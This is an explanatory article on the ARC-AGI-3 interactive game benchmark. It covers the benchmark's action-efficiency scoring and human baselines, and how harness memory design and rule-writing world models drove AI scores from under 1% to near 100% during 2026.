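ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, uses games without instructions to test whether a model can learn something for which it has had no such training. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo and a click on a cell. The player must work out what the keys do and how to win. A language model receives only the message "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win," and directions for submitting its moves.

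Each game has several levels, and later ones combine ideas from earlier ones. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and they advance only when the player acts, so speed doesn't matter. Finishing a level is the only clear sign of success. The designers aimed for levels that a player pressing keys at random would finish less than once in 10,000 tries, with some leniency for the first level. An agent that starts from scratch therefore faces an almost pure case of the sparse-reward problem.

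The score measures data efficiency directly, because it counts actions and ignores computing. If the human reference player needs $h$ actions for a level on first seeing it, and the agent needs $a$, the agent scores

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A cap limits the credit for using fewer actions than the person. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person on a level scores 25% for it, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, with weights rising from 1 to 5 in a five-level game. An agent that matches the person on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or about 47%.

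The human figure comes from tests in San Francisco, where ten members of the public tried each game. For each level, it is the median number of actions among the players who finished, or the higher of the two middle counts if an even number finished. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two of the ten finished each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

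### From 12.58% to 100%

In the summer of 2025, the foundation held a preview competition with six games, three of them hidden from the competitors. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) report in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* that more than 1,200 people played these games and mostly succeeded. The best AI entry was StochasticGoose, a small reinforcement learner from the company Tufa Labs, which scored 12.58%. It was a convolutional network, the kind of image-processing network that DQN used, and it learned which actions would change the screen. It then tried as many of those actions as it could, which could finish a level by chance.

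The final benchmark has 135 games, 110 of them hidden, and it penalizes wasted actions far more heavily. StochasticGoose's approach did badly under those conditions, so its 12.58% isn't comparable with later scores. At launch, the best language model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, and three others from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored less.

The models failed mostly because they did not understand the games. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the foundation's study of 160 games played by two slightly later models, both of which scored under 1%. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) summarises the study as showing that the models could see what an action did and still draw the wrong conclusion about how the game worked. They also mistook the game for a different one, or finished a level without learning anything they could use on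 the next.

The harness, the software that connects a model to the game, caused part of the trouble. In July, OpenAI found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much.

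GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on hidden games with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. Astra scored 99.9% with a "provider adapter", which keeps the reasoning and summarises long histories. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

Later models show the same gap. In the table, the standard scores for models after Astra come from Faisal, and the exact figure for Claude Fable 5.2 in the last column comes from ARC Prize's results list. The list doesn't include the harness, but the run presumably used an adapter.

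| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Comparisons between models should use scores from the same harness. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many reports, including one in the same publication, compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though only the second score came from the standard harness. Constantin also notes that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none. Memory of earlier moves evidently mattered more than additional reasoning about the next move.

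The adapter score is the better measure of whether an AI system can learn an unfamiliar game. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, and the adapter lets the model do the same without telling it anything about the games. The foundation originally objected to harnesses built for particular games. One of those had raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another.

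Success also still depends on the model. In the autumn, small or cheap models such as Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored under 6% on ARC Prize's list. But Tufa Labs scored 72.56% to win the 2026 competition, whose entries had to run offline. ARC Prize reports that by June the company had replaced its convolutional network with an open language model of 27 billion parameters that plays by writing and running Python. Its developers found that their handmade tools hindered the model.

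### Learning without changing the weights

These language models don't update their weights while they play. They adapt in context, meaning that their record of earlier moves and reasoning is part of the input for the next move. AdA, DeepMind's agent with a large memory, learned new tasks in a similar way, but only within the simulated world where it had trained. The language models had instead trained on text and images, and through reinforcement learning on other tasks, before they played ARC-AGI-3.

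Developers may also have trained them on similar puzzles. The foundation found that Gemini 3 used the correct colour code for an earlier ARC benchmark without being told it, which suggests that such puzzles were in its training data. Practice on thousands of invented games would make a high score less surprising, much as training on thousands of levels helped agents in CoinRun. The score would still be meaningful, because the hidden games are deliberately different from the public ones and the model has to work out each one's rules.

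In Lehmann and colleagues' experiments, Claude Opus 5 used very little experience by the standards of deep reinforcement learning. It completed all 183 levels of the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games in 6,641 actions, an average of 266 per game, whereas the Atari 100k benchmark allows 100,000 per game. This comparison exaggerates the difference in data efficiency, because Atari games need quick reactions and ARC-AGI-3's designers made their games learnable within minutes. Even so, an agent learning from scratch could hardly have found its first reward in most of the ARC-AGI-3 games within 266 actions.

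Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game if the run covered the 55 games reserved for testing such models, while the human testers received about $20 per completed game. The model needs little experience because it does so much computation on each piece.

Unlike changes to the weights, what a model learns about a game in context is lost when the context is cleared, unless someone saves it. In-context learning is therefore better suited to adapting to a new task than to accumulating skills over years.

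### Writing down the rules

ARC Prize noticed that Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of objects and plan moves. These rules are a world model made of written symbols, whereas DreamerV3's world model uses lists of numbers. Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs symbolic models, welcomed the result in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) but said that nobody knows how robust the ability is. Marcus expects Astra to struggle with open-ended real-world tasks.

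StochasticGoose also learned a very small kind of world model during play, which predicted whether an action would change the screen. This let it avoid useless clicks, but it couldn't predict what the change would be or whether it would help, so it couldn't use the model to plan. A network that starts from random weights needs many examples to learn even that much, while a language model can propose a complete rule after seeing a key press move a block once.

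In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe Schema, a system in which a language model writes each game's rules as code, tests the code against every move so far, and uses it to search for a plan. If the game then does something the code didn't predict, Schema cancels the remaining moves and the model revises the code. Schema's score of 98.98% on the public games is somewhat inflated, because the team used a second model to replay any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result.

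Lehmann and colleagues tested whether more accurate programs lead to better play. Their system, Tycho, ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the 25 public games in four ways. In one, the model decided whether and when to call a second agent to build or repair a program, and Tycho scored 88.49%. In another, Tycho automatically repaired the program after every failed prediction. The programs became much more accurate, but the score fell to 83.07%.

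Each version was run only once, so the five-point difference could be chance, but a large gain in accuracy clearly brought no large gain in play. Lehmann and colleagues explain that a program can reproduce every move so far and still be wrong about the goal, or be right about details that don't affect the next decision. Simpler memory can also be enough. PRO-LONG, which only stores every move in a log that the model can search with code, scored 94.6% in a single pass with Claude Fable 5.

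Stronger models need less of this help. With Tycho, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on the public games, and NVIDIA (2026) reports the same score for Opus 5 in its own agent system. People built those systems with knowledge of the public games, which are easier than the hidden ones. Two weeks after NVIDIA's report, Astra scored nearly as high on hidden games with a general-purpose adapter. It also wrote down the rules, though no harness required it to.
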